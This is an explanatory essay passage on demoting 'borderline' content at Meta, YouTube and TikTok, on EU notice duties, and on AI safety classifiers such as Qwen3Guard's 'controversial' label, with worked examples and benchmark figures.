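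According to *What is “borderline” content on YouTube?*, a blog post by the marketing firm Engage Web, however, YouTube found that average watch time rose after it began to demote tabloid-style videos, and found no evidence that videos promoting outlandish theories, such as a flat Earth, were more engaging than authoritative ones. Facebook and YouTube could both be right. An outrageous post can collect comments from people who spend five seconds on it, which would count as engagement on Facebook but add little to YouTube's watch time. A flat-Earth video also need not be close to breaking any rule.

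### The distribution curve

Zuckerberg proposes reducing distribution as content gets closer to the limit, so that the most provocative posts no longer get the most attention. The penalty has to be steep for this to work. In the invented example below, each post would reach 10,000 readers without demotion, and the author wants as many reactions as possible.

| Post | Reactions per 100 readers | Reactions, no demotion | Reactions, gentle curve | Reactions, steep curve |
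|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I disagree with the minister's tax" | 2 | 200 | 200 (10,000 readers) | 200 (10,000 readers) |
| "That minister is a fool" | 4 | 400 | 300 (7,500 readers) | 160 (4,000 readers) |
| "Someone should slap that minister" | 8 | 800 | 400 (5,000 readers) | 120 (1,500 readers) |

The gentle curve halves the audience of the slap post, but the post still gets twice as many reactions as the mild one. Because readers react to the slap post four times as often, Facebook would have to cut that post's audience to less than a quarter before the mild post got more reactions.

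This argument fills a gap in the first view, whose calculation does not explain demotion well because it leaves out any benefit from discouraging similar posts. That benefit depends on authors working out why their audience shrank, which is hard when a platform demotes posts secretly.

A platform could also reduce the incentive without identifying borderline content. The psychoftech newsletter's *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* recommends design changes that require no judgement about what people say, such as adding friction or removing incentives for comments and shares. If provocative posts spread because the ranking system rewards comments, Facebook could reward comments less. Zuckerberg's evidence therefore supports reducing the incentive, but it does not show that the platform needs a separate category of content.

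### Close to the limit, or possibly over it

Platforms reduce the reach of two kinds of content that people call borderline. The first is content that the platform judges to be allowed but close to the limit, which is the kind Zuckerberg's argument is about. The second is content that may break a rule. Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* covers posts that Meta's systems predict are violations but nobody has confirmed. If Meta confirms the violation, it removes the post. Meta's *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021) announced revised definitions of both kinds.

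Suppose Facebook shows "Someone should slap that minister" to only 20 of the retired teacher's 40 followers. It could have either of two reasons, and the teacher loses the same 20 readers in both cases. A member of staff may have read the post and judged it acceptable but close to a threat. Or nobody may have read it, and Facebook may have halved the audience because the classifier gave the post a score of 0.6 and a smaller audience limits the damage while the post waits for review.

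The difference matters when a reviewer finds that the post is only grumbling. If Facebook demoted the post in case it broke the rules, it no longer has a reason to restrict it, and all forty followers should see it. If Facebook was penalising closeness to the limit, the penalty stays, because the reviewer has only confirmed that the post is allowed. To appeal the first kind of demotion, the teacher would have to show that the post is not a threat, but to appeal the second, the teacher would have to show that it is not even close to one.

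A better classifier would reduce demotions that hedge against uncertainty, but it would only make demotions for closeness to the line more precise. Only demotion for closeness fits the fourth view, so the fact that a platform demotes posts is weak evidence for that view. The two grounds can also overlap. Meta adjusts how much it demotes a post according to how confident its systems are and how often the author has broken its rules before. A teacher with previous violations might therefore lose more readers than someone with none would for the same words.

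In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021) argues that platforms have moved away from treating each post as a separate question of rights. They now rely on proportionality, which means weighing speech against society's other interests, and on probability, because enforcement at their scale always involves error. Proportionality can justify a mild restriction on a mildly harmful post, and probability can justify a temporary one on a post that may turn out to be harmless.

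### What the platforms do now

Meta no longer reduces the reach of borderline content for everyone. It dropped the separate guideline for such content in October 2023 in favour of personalised ranking, according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. Facebook now makes such content, including profanity and borderline hate speech, less visible to people who prefer not to see it. Meta still lists probable violations among the content it demotes, though it dropped fourteen other guidelines in July 2025. The slap post could come under either policy, since the list of probable violations includes violence and incitement.

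Meta applies further standards to recommendations, meaning posts and accounts that users have not chosen to follow. According to Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content*, the company tries not to recommend anything objectionable, sensitive or unsuitable for younger viewers. A post can therefore reach its author's followers as usual but not be recommended to other users.

YouTube also acts mainly on recommendations. The policy it announced in 2019 covers borderline content and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting a phony miracle cure for a serious illness. These videos stay on the site, where subscribers and people who search for them can still watch them. In a March 2026 report under the EU's code on disinformation, YouTube still listed curbing the spread of harmful misinformation alongside removing videos that break its rules.

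TikTok has the most explicit middle tier. Its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) includes the Community Guidelines that took effect in September 2025. They list "FYF ineligible" content, which TikTok leaves up but does not recommend in the For You feed, the stream of videos that most users see first. TikTok may also make some of this content harder to find in search. The tier contains both kinds of borderline content and some content that is neither.

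| Apparent reason | Examples of ineligible content |
|---|---|
| Less harmful than banned content | Statements that may demean protected groups; false claims about treating the common cold |
| Doubt about the facts | Unverified claims about a crisis; realistic scenes that may be AI-generated and could mislead |
| Neither | Clips with somebody else's watermark; advertising without the required disclosure |

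TikTok says it excludes unverified information about crises "to be cautious", which sounds like a hedge against uncertainty. The common cold example is different, since TikTok may be certain that the claim is false and still consider the harm too small for a ban. Its rule on violence has no such middle tier, so a video in which the teacher calls for somebody to slap a minister would have to be either allowed or banned.

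### How much reach falls

The largest published effect comes from YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019). It reports that YouTube had made more than 30 changes to recommendations since January of that year, and that Americans spent an average of 70% less time watching borderline content and harmful misinformation recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. YouTube extended the changes to all its markets by March 2021.

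The 70% fall comes from YouTube's own before-and-after comparison, and YouTube describes no control group. The company also made major changes to its rules on hate speech and harassment in 2019, so some videos that were borderline in January may have been banned by December. YouTube's many changes aimed at producing such a fall probably caused much of it, but their exact contribution is unknown. YouTube's own systems and evaluators also decide which videos count as borderline, so any they overlook are neither demoted nor included in the statistics.

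The total audience fell by less than 70% if people also found these videos in other ways. For example, a video that got half its watch time from such recommendations would lose 35% of its total watch time. The trade site Tubefilter (2022) points out that the policy works only on YouTube, so links on other sites can still spread a video.

Tubefilter also reports that YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, said "significantly below 1%" of views on borderline content come from recommendations. If so, the recommendation system had almost stopped spreading it. But Mohan may have meant a share of all views on the site, which is apparently how YouTube measures its own target of keeping recommended borderline content below 0.5% of views. His figure would then be much less impressive, because all borderline content, recommended or not, accounts for only a fraction of 1% of viewing.

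These figures don't show whether creators now make fewer borderline videos, as Zuckerberg's argument predicts. Researchers have tested for a similar effect on behaviour at Facebook's thresholds for hiding and deleting comments.

### Telling the author

Authors can see that a post has disappeared, but a demoted post looks much like an unpopular one. TikTok's American users can find out that a video is ineligible for recommendation, read the reason and appeal, but only in an analytics menu that they must first switch on. YouTube promises notice and an appeal when it disables comments on a video or limits it to adults, but its description of reduced recommendations mentions neither.

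The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain demotions. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post's visibility because the post is illegal or incompatible with its terms must send the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automation and the ways to challenge it. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. The Act exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from the notice requirement, which addresses a possible objection that notices teach spammers how to avoid detection.

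The duty to explain a demotion applies more clearly when a platform demotes a post as a probable violation, because it is then acting on a suspected breach of its terms. If the platform accepts that a post is allowed but demotes it for being close to the line, it could argue that there is no breach to explain. That argument is weaker if the terms list what the platform will not recommend, as TikTok's guidelines do. It is also unclear whether Meta owes an author a notice when it ranks a post lower only for readers who dislike such content.

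The Amsterdam District Court applied the duty in July 2024. X had made the researcher Danny Mekić's account harder to find after its software flagged a post about a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. The court found that X had broken the Act by failing to give him a proper explanation. Mekić knew to sue because he noticed that people could not find his account, but many authors will not notice that they have been demoted.

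Compliance with the wider complaints system is also poor. KPMG reviewed the audits that the Act requires and found that content moderation duties received the most negative opinions, with internal complaint handling among the worst. Those opinions cover removals as well as demotions, so they do not show how often platforms fail to report a demotion.

### A vague category of lawful speech

Critics also object that the middle tier is as vague as the rules around it. When YouTube announced its policy in 2019, Gizmodo asked who would define "borderline", and a spokesperson replied that the company did not determine this itself and pointed to outside evaluators. According to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*, these evaluators are separate from the reviewers who enforce its rules and train on the public guidelines Google uses for search results. YouTube may therefore be demoting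 videos more because they are poor quality or unreliable than because they come close to breaking a particular rule.

TikTok publishes many concrete examples, but they do not remove the vagueness. It bans misinformation that could cause "significant" harm and defines that term, but it relies on examples to explain the "moderate" harm that makes a video ineligible. Companies also move content between tiers. According to Meta's change log, the company stopped listing violence-inducing conspiracy networks as borderline in December 2021 because it had started to remove that content. In June 2023 it stopped demoting borderline posts about vaccines.

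But a gradual curve can make vagueness matter less. Suppose two reviewers place the slap post at 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the limit, and reach falls steadily from 100% at 0.5 to zero at 1. The post would get 60% of its normal audience under the first score and 40% under the second. If the platform instead removed everything above 0.75, the same disagreement would decide whether anybody saw the post. This defence works less well for TikTok's For You feed, where a video is either eligible or not.

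The political objection is that demotion penalises people for lawful speech that breaks no platform rules. In the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), American Republicans criticise a handbook on borderline content for covering "populist rhetoric", "political satire" and "anti-government/anti-EU" content. The EU Internet Forum, a European Commission initiative, had published the handbook for technology companies by 2023. The Republicans' account is partisan, and the handbook's title limits it to content related to violent extremism, so their criticism does not show that the Commission wanted platforms to demote satire in general. But labels this broad could easily lead a cautious company to restrict ordinary criticism of a government.

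One reply is that demotion restricts speech less than removal does. After a case about a claimed COVID-19 cure, the Oversight Board told Facebook to consider tools less intrusive than removal and to rank its options by how far they limit expression. But demotion protects the teacher only if Facebook would otherwise have deleted the post, in which case the teacher gains 20 readers. If Facebook would have left the post alone, the teacher loses 20.

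Platforms rarely make that comparison in public. The Oversight Board's *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* reviews the risk reports that large platforms file under the Digital Services Act. It found that companies and their auditors struggle to explain why the companies' measures are proportionate, and focus more on whether the measures work.

Zuckerberg proposed making the reduction the default and letting readers switch it off, since the content breaks no rule. Meta now has a setting that lets users change how strongly it demotes problematic or low-quality content in their feeds, but the teacher cannot change it for the forty followers.

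## The fourth view in AI safety: a "controversial" label

Some safety classifiers for AI assistants also have a middle category. Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, checks both users' requests and an assistant's answers. Most such classifiers label content either "safe" or "unsafe", but Qwen3Guard can also label it "controversial". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this label for content "whose harmfulness may be context-dependent or subject to disagreement across different applications".

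The definition combines two kinds of case. The meaning of a message like "See you after school tomorrow" depends on context. An erotic short story has a plain meaning, but a site for romance writers may accept it while a homework helper refuses it, and both may have clear rules. The story fits the fourth view well, since applications would still treat it differently if the classifier were perfect. Neither case is quite like the post about slapping a minister, where a single rule is unclear.

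The instructions that Qwen3Guard receives with each request contain a third description of a controversial request, as one that somebody could misread or misuse to obtain unsafe content. The question about which cleaning products give off a dangerous gas would fit this description, even if every application would answer it.

Qwen3Guard has two modes for handling the label. Strict mode treats controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe.

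### Building the label from disagreements

Zhao and colleagues had few examples marked as controversial, so they used disagreements between models to find more. They started with about 1.19 million requests and answers. People had labelled some of these, and several Qwen models voted on the rest. The team then followed these steps:

1. Split the examples into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a stricter and a looser model on half A by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.
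3. Run both models on half B, and label an item controversial if one model calls it safe and the other calls it unsafe.
4. Swap the halves to find the controversial items in A.

A further round of training and relabelling, with the larger model Qwen3-32B as the teacher, removed some of the remaining errors.

The technical report gives conflicting accounts of step 2. According to one passage, doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive. According to the next, the stricter model got the extra safe examples and the looser model got the extra unsafe ones. The first account is more plausible, because a model trained mostly on safe examples will tend to label borderline items "safe". This inconsistency does not affect which items are controversial, since an item gets that label regardless of which model classifies it as unsafe.

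The ratio of safe to unsafe training examples affects how many items get the "controversial" label, but Zhao and colleagues do not publish the ratios they used. Suppose the looser model is trained on three safe examples for every unsafe one. In theory, this divides its odds of "unsafe" by three, so it labels an item unsafe only if a model trained on equal numbers would score it above 0.75. With the opposite ratio, the stricter model labels everything above 0.25 unsafe. The two models therefore conflict on items scored between 0.25 and 0.75. With ratios of nine to one, they would conflict between 0.1 and 0.9.

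The controversial category is therefore similar to a band of scores between two thresholds. The curry joke, the school message and the slap post all scored 0.6 in the earlier example, so all three would get the label.

### Strict and loose scores

Zhao and colleagues measure performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. Precision is the share of flagged items that are labeled harmful in the benchmark, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. For example, if a classifier flags 120 requests, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones in a benchmark, precision is 75%, recall is 90% and F1 is 81.8 out of 100.

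The largest version of Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, got these F1 scores on requests in English.

| Benchmark | Strict: controversial counts as unsafe | Loose: controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

The classifier's labels are the same in both columns, and only the treatment of "controversial" changes. Strict mode does worse on ToxicChat because it flags many requests that the benchmark counts as harmless, which lowers precision. Loose mode does worse on Aegis because it misses many requests that the benchmark counts as harmful, which lowers recall. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Aegis follows a stricter policy than ToxicChat.

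The history of Aegis supports them. In *AEGIS* (2024), Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues gave annotators of this Nvidia dataset a middle label, "Needs Caution", so that ambiguous items would not have to count as unsafe. But *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) reports that evaluations on Aegis always count those items as unsafe. They make up 148 of the 1,199 test items, so the benchmark is strict partly because of how researchers score it.

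In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) kept the "Needs Caution" label in the successor dataset and noted that a system can either block or allow such items, depending on how it interprets the label. The advantage of strict mode shrinks from 15.4 points on Aegis to 3.6 on Aegis 2.0. A more lenient policy could explain this, but the newer dataset also takes its requests from more sources, so the comparison is weak evidence for that explanation.

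Part of the pattern could appear even if every benchmark followed the same policy. About two-thirds of the Aegis test items count as harmful, while most requests in ToxicChat are harmless. An item that a model rates as equally likely to be harmful or harmless is therefore more likely to be harmful if it comes from Aegis than from ToxicChat. Strict mode would do better on Aegis, and loose mode on ToxicChat, even if the category reflected only the model's uncertainty.

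The largest model's published average of 90.0 on seven English benchmarks of requests also depends on choosing the better mode for each benchmark. The average is 86.2 in strict mode alone and 86.3 in loose mode alone. An operator who knows its own policy can choose the mode, but one who doesn't should expect about 86.

The mode matters much less for answers. The two modes are within two points of each other on six of the seven English benchmarks of answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some benchmarks allow doubtful requests because the assistant may still answer safely, while others block them. Classifying a finished answer also takes less guesswork, because the text includes what the assistant told the user.

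### A disputed policy or a weak model?

Changing the training mix can flip a verdict for either reason. If half the annotators of similar posts applied a strict policy and half a lenient one, even the best possible model would score such posts near 0.5, and the two Qwen models would give conflicting verdicts. They could also give conflicting verdicts on the curry joke, but more training data would remove the joke from the category and leave the disputed posts in it.

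Results in other languages suggest some weakness in the model. On RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic prompts in many languages, switching the largest model from strict to loose mode lowers F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, but from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic, so the model must have labeled many harmful Arabic prompts controversial. Annotators may judge toxicity differently in Arabic, but policy disputes alone are unlikely to explain a drop more than twice as large as in English. The amount of training data does not fully explain it either, since Spanish had less than Arabic and its F1 drops by only 11.5 points.

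Evidence from political requests suggests the opposite. *TWGuard* (2026) examined 21 harmless requests from a Taiwanese test that Qwen3Guard flagged in strict mode, and 18 were about politics. One asked an assistant to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine. The request is easy to understand, but whether an assistant should answer it depends on where the service operates. However, strict mode flags both unsafe and controversial items, so some of the 18 may have been labeled unsafe.

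An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing the policy and keeping everything else fixed. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) did this with four small commercial language models that judged records of AI agents' actions against a written policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the models responded to the policy. But moving the exceptions to the front of the policy, without changing its meaning, also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the models' normal random variation.

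The models also tended to flip on different items. For any two of them, fewer than a fifth of the items that flipped for either one flipped for both. If being controversial were a property of the content, different models should flip on mostly the same items. Weng and colleagues changed the wording of a policy, not the training mix, so their result does not settle the question for Qwen3Guard. A useful test would be to repeat Qwen's procedure with models from another company and count how many items get the label both times.

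### The case for an adjustable threshold

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) criticises the controversial label as a "lumped uncertainty region" that an operator must accept or reject as a whole. A creative-writing service might want to allow political content but remain strict about self-harm, which a single switch between strict and loose does not allow. The paper presents a rival product that lets the operator choose which categories to check and set a threshold on the model's probability that the content is unsafe.

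The objection is partly wrong about Qwen3Guard, which also names a category for each controversial item. An operator could therefore allow controversial items about politics and block those about self-harm. But within a category, the operator can't separate mild cases from serious ones, or a misunderstood joke from a real dispute. Oesterling and colleagues explain that the source of disagreement matters because annotators' mistakes call for better training, an unclear policy calls for better wording, and differences in values call for deliberation about whose views to include. An operator can't determine from the label which of these is needed.

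The alternative is also less flexible than it sounds. Wang and Li criticise Qwen3Guard for having no separate policy for each category, but their formula applies one threshold per check to all the selected categories. An operator who wanted a different threshold for self-harm would apparently have to run a separate check. Wang and Li also publish only one score per benchmark, so their results do not show how well their product adapts when the threshold changes.

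An older experiment gives their basic idea some support. Ghosh and colleagues trained the same model twice, once with "Needs Caution" counted as unsafe and once with it counted as safe. The first version had the higher F1 on Aegis (0.85 against 0.76), and the second had the higher F1 on OpenAI's dataset (0.77 against 0.68). But the two versions ranked items from safe to harmful almost equally well on both benchmarks. The middle label seems to have mainly moved the threshold, which an operator could do without a third label.

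A threshold works across policies only if the score measures severity. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 requests that people had sorted into five levels of severity. The strict policy treated only the lowest level as safe, while the loose policy treated the lowest three as safe. Even with a threshold tuned for each policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one.

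Some of that fall occurs because F1 tends to be lower when harmful items are rarer. Half the requests are harmful under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 66.7 under the strict policy and 40 under the loose one. The test also compared only the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", leaving out "controversial", so it may underrate Qwen3Guard.

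Ding and colleagues' classifier lost less than six points on the same requests. It gives each item a severity score from 0 to 100, which it learned from another model's ratings under written guidelines. This probably helps because a likely violation isn't always a severe one. A classifier may be 99% sure that a mild insult breaks a strict rule, but a loose policy would still allow it. The fourth view covers content less harmful than banned content, so a severity score fits it better than a probability or a label built from conflicting verdicts.

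### Reading the operator's own policy

Other developers drop the general middle category and have the classifier read the operator's rules. *ShieldLM* (2024), an early example, could apply a set of "loose rules". Under one of them, the classifier should not count an answer as unsafe just because it has several possible readings, if most of those readings are safe. In *SingGuard* (2026), operators can narrow, expand or replace the rules without retraining the model. A romance site and a homework helper could then use the same classifier and get different but definite answers about the erotic story.

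This works only if the classifier follows the rules it is given. *LPG* (2026) tested that by deleting only the rules that harmful items broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model designed to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. It seems to have relied heavily on its own standard for what is unsafe. Accuracy also varies with the test. A version of *AdaGuard* (2026), which judges AI agents' behaviour by rules that users write, was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another.

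### Do people agree on the middle?

Zhao and colleagues checked their automatic safety labels against a small set that people had labelled, but they don't report testing whether people consider the controversial items disputed. Wang and Li call the label "human-validated", which does not match the procedure the Qwen team describes.

*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) presents a classifier for text and images with four outputs: allow, warn, review and refuse. People labeled the middle two categories. Two annotators agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 initial labels, and when both chose a middle category, they chose the same one 91% of the time.

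The 91% leaves out items for which only one annotator chose a middle label. The annotators disagreed on 4,032 items, and only 518 of those disagreements were between "warn" and "review". Even if exactly one annotator chose a middle label in every other disagreement, both would have chosen one for 62% of the items where either did, compared with about 16% by chance. People can therefore agree reasonably well on which items need an intermediate response. But these annotators were choosing an action, whereas Qwen's label is supposed to identify content that different applications would treat differently.

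## Fifth view: the middle tier should shrink

People who hold the fifth view think platforms far too often demote posts on the suspicion that they break a rule. They think most of these posts should reach their usual audience.

Of the 900 invented posts in the first section that score between 0.2 and 0.9, 540 break no rule. A platform that halved the audience of every post in this band would restrict those 540 along with the 360 violations. The scores in that example are accurate; with an overconfident classifier, like the one Yadav audited, an even larger share of the band would be harmless. Authors who never notice a demotion can't appeal it, so the mistake may last.

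Meta's management came to accept much of this criticism. In late 2024 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that "too often harmless content gets taken down or restricted", according to The National News Desk's *Meta says it’s moderating too harshly*.

### Three different proposals

People who call for lighter moderation often conflate three proposals: demoting fewer posts, requiring a higher score before removing a post, and employing fewer human reviewers. Suppose Facebook removes posts that score 0.9 or higher, and halves the audience of posts that score between 0.2 and 0.9 until a person has reviewed them.

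| Change | "Someone should slap that minister", scored 0.6 | A post scored 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 followers see it until a person reviews it | Software removes it |
| Stop demoting | All 40 followers see it until a person reviews it | Software removes it |
| Raise the removal threshold to 0.97 | 20 of 40 followers see it until a person reviews it | Half its audience sees it until a person reviews it |
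| Replace the reviewers with AI | 20 of 40 followers see it until an AI model reviews it | Software removes it |

Raising the removal threshold from 0.9 to 0.97 widens the middle band, because posts scored between those values join it. The band shrinks only if the platform also raises the lower threshold, or allows these posts without reviewing or demoting them. Replacing the reviewers moves neither threshold, so a platform could dismiss all its reviewers and keep its thresholds unchanged. It could also stop demoting posts and hire more reviewers.

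### What Meta changed in 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta would return to its "roots around free expression" (Zuckerberg, 2025, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*). Meta estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded its action against large spam attacks. The company said it would end most demotions of content that its systems only predicted to be a violation, and would require much higher confidence before removing content.

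The announcement concerned posts that might be over the limit, not the permitted but provocative posts that Zuckerberg had wanted to demote in 2018.

Where Meta ends a demotion, a post with a middling score gets the same audience as a post scored 0.01. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes several further changes, which affect the thresholds in different ways:

- Meta raised the scores at which its systems remove content automatically.
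- It switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them. A system that is switched off has no threshold at all.
- In some cases it required more than one layer of review before a removal. If each of two reviewers independently removes 10% of harmless posts and 90% of violations, requiring both to agree cuts wrongful removals to 1%, but the share of violations they catch also falls, to 81%.
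- For less severe violations, it relied more on users' reports before taking action.

The last change returns many posts to plain "allow". An insult that scores 0.85 for bullying can now stay up, with its full audience, until somebody complains. This may work fairly well when the target sees it, but it works badly in a closed group whose members all enjoy the insult. Bluesky's experience is not encouraging, since its moderators had missed every post in Singh and colleagues' random sample that called for a manual label.

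Meta kept more of the middle tier for teenagers. It still hides some harmful content from them, such as bullying, without waiting for a report. It also began using large language models to remove posts from the review queue when the models classified them as harmless with high confidence. This narrows the review band from below and leaves reviewers more time for posts that are more likely to break the rules.

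Free-speech groups mostly welcomed the changes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was encouraged that Meta recognised the mistakes caused by automated flagging. It hoped the lighter restrictions would apply to everyone, including LGBTQ+ users, and not only to contested topics in American politics. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, also approved but was unsure whether the plans would work. Tech Policy Press' *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes That Transcend Politics* praises the effort to reduce mistakes but accepts that politics partly explains the timing.

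### Fewer mistakes and fewer removals

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By the next quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), weekly mistakes there had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began.

Later in the year Meta started to publish its precision, the share of its actions that were correct. Staff estimate it by rechecking samples, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The news aggregator Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives wrongful removals for those three months as at least 36.5 million and 16.2 million, respectively. At the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to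 Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Meta also acted against less content in many policy areas in early 2025, and it attributes the drop partly to the same changes. Users appealed less, and Meta restored less content. The example of 10,000 invented posts shows that all of this could happen without improvement in the classifiers.

| Removal threshold | Posts removed | Wrongful removals | Precision | Missed violations |
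|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 125 | 69% | 270 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 95% | 450 |

Raising the threshold eliminates 96% of the wrongful removals, and precision looks far better. But the classifier is the same, and total errors rise from 395 to 455. The change is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed violation. In the terms of the first view, someone who supports the change is giving more weight to wrongful blocks.

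Meta's figures suggest that much of the drop in its mistakes came from removing less. The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong. That share went from between 10% and 20% in December 2024 to about 10% in late 2025, so it roughly halved at best. If American error rates were similar to the global ones, a fall of more than 75% in mistakes means removals fell by about half or more. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different months and places. Meta also made some changes that could improve accuracy without reducing removals, such as giving classifiers additional signals.

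This is consistent with the fifth view, whose supporters wanted platforms to remove less of the doubtful content. But precision doesn't count the violations that Meta misses. It also covers only removals, not posts whose reach Meta reduced, so these numbers don't show how accurate the demotions were or what happened when most of them ended.

### Which violations became more common

Meta measures missed violations through prevalence, an estimate of the share of all content views that go to violating content. It reported little change in prevalence for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook.

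| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | Higher again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how staff label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
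| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half, from about one view in 1,500 to one in 500. It is uncertain how much of the rise came from the policy change, because new labelling practices and world events also contributed. The spring 2025 increase is the best evidence of a trade-off, since Meta attributes it to the work on reducing mistakes and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Meta responded with further measures, including better guidance on enforcement.

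The trends in other categories were less clear. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views in early 2025, after a surge in March. It rose again in the summer, largely because of the labelling changes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also attributes a rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to labelling. On Facebook, nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views between late 2025 and spring 2026, and Meta credits language models that found posts its earlier systems had missed. So a platform can sometimes miss fewer violations without going back to demoting posts it only suspects of breaking the rules.

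Outside critics report more harm. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This does not necessarily contradict Meta's numbers, because Meta also loosened some of its rules in January 2025 and prevalence counts only what the current rules forbid. Meta's statistics could therefore leave out comments that campaigners consider hateful.

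Meta said in March 2026 that its later reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, which will make them harder to compare with earlier ones. If similar models are used for enforcement and measurement, both may miss the same posts.

### The case for replacing reviewers

Unlike its 2025 changes, Meta's plan to rely more on AI is based on the argument that language models now judge posts better than human reviewers do.

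Meta (2026) set out the plan in March, in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*. The company would introduce the new systems over the next few years, each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. Meta would rely less on outside contractors, which include Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, as well as work in areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their methods. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

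In Meta's early tests, the new systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can add capacity in any of them when needed. That would help with the shortage of moderators in some languages, which limited Twitter in Tonneau and colleagues' simulation.

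The change then happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a June Financial Times report that AI already handled half of review tasks and would handle 90% by the end of the year. The headline refers to staff, but the 90% is a share of tasks. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of the same report, adds that the target applies only to some types of content. In the EU, Meta's moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 during 2026, according to Social Media Today.

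The Financial Times reported that Meta's shift from human reviewers to AI moderation should save billions of dollars a year. Sources quoted in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* believe the main purpose is to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies this and points to the quality of the models' decisions. It says that in its tests since March, they have made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations.

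If human reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, then on Meta's figures AI would remove 990 correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. This gain is useful, and AI can also work faster and at any hour. But it is much smaller than the gain for sexual solicitation, so other areas must have improved less or got worse.

### What employees and critics fear

*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the transition had been "a mess". They said some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and learned that they no longer existed. They also said that the AI often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left up, and that users found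 it harder to get such mistakes corrected, even if they knew somebody at the company.

Meta replied with the averages of 13% and 10%, and said that users can appeal. The employees gave no error rates, and some may fear for their own jobs. But their account and Meta's could both be accurate. As a hypothetical example, AI could make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on cases that depend on context.

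| Cases | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 950 routine cases | 95 | 76 |
| 50 cases that depend on context | 10 | 15 |
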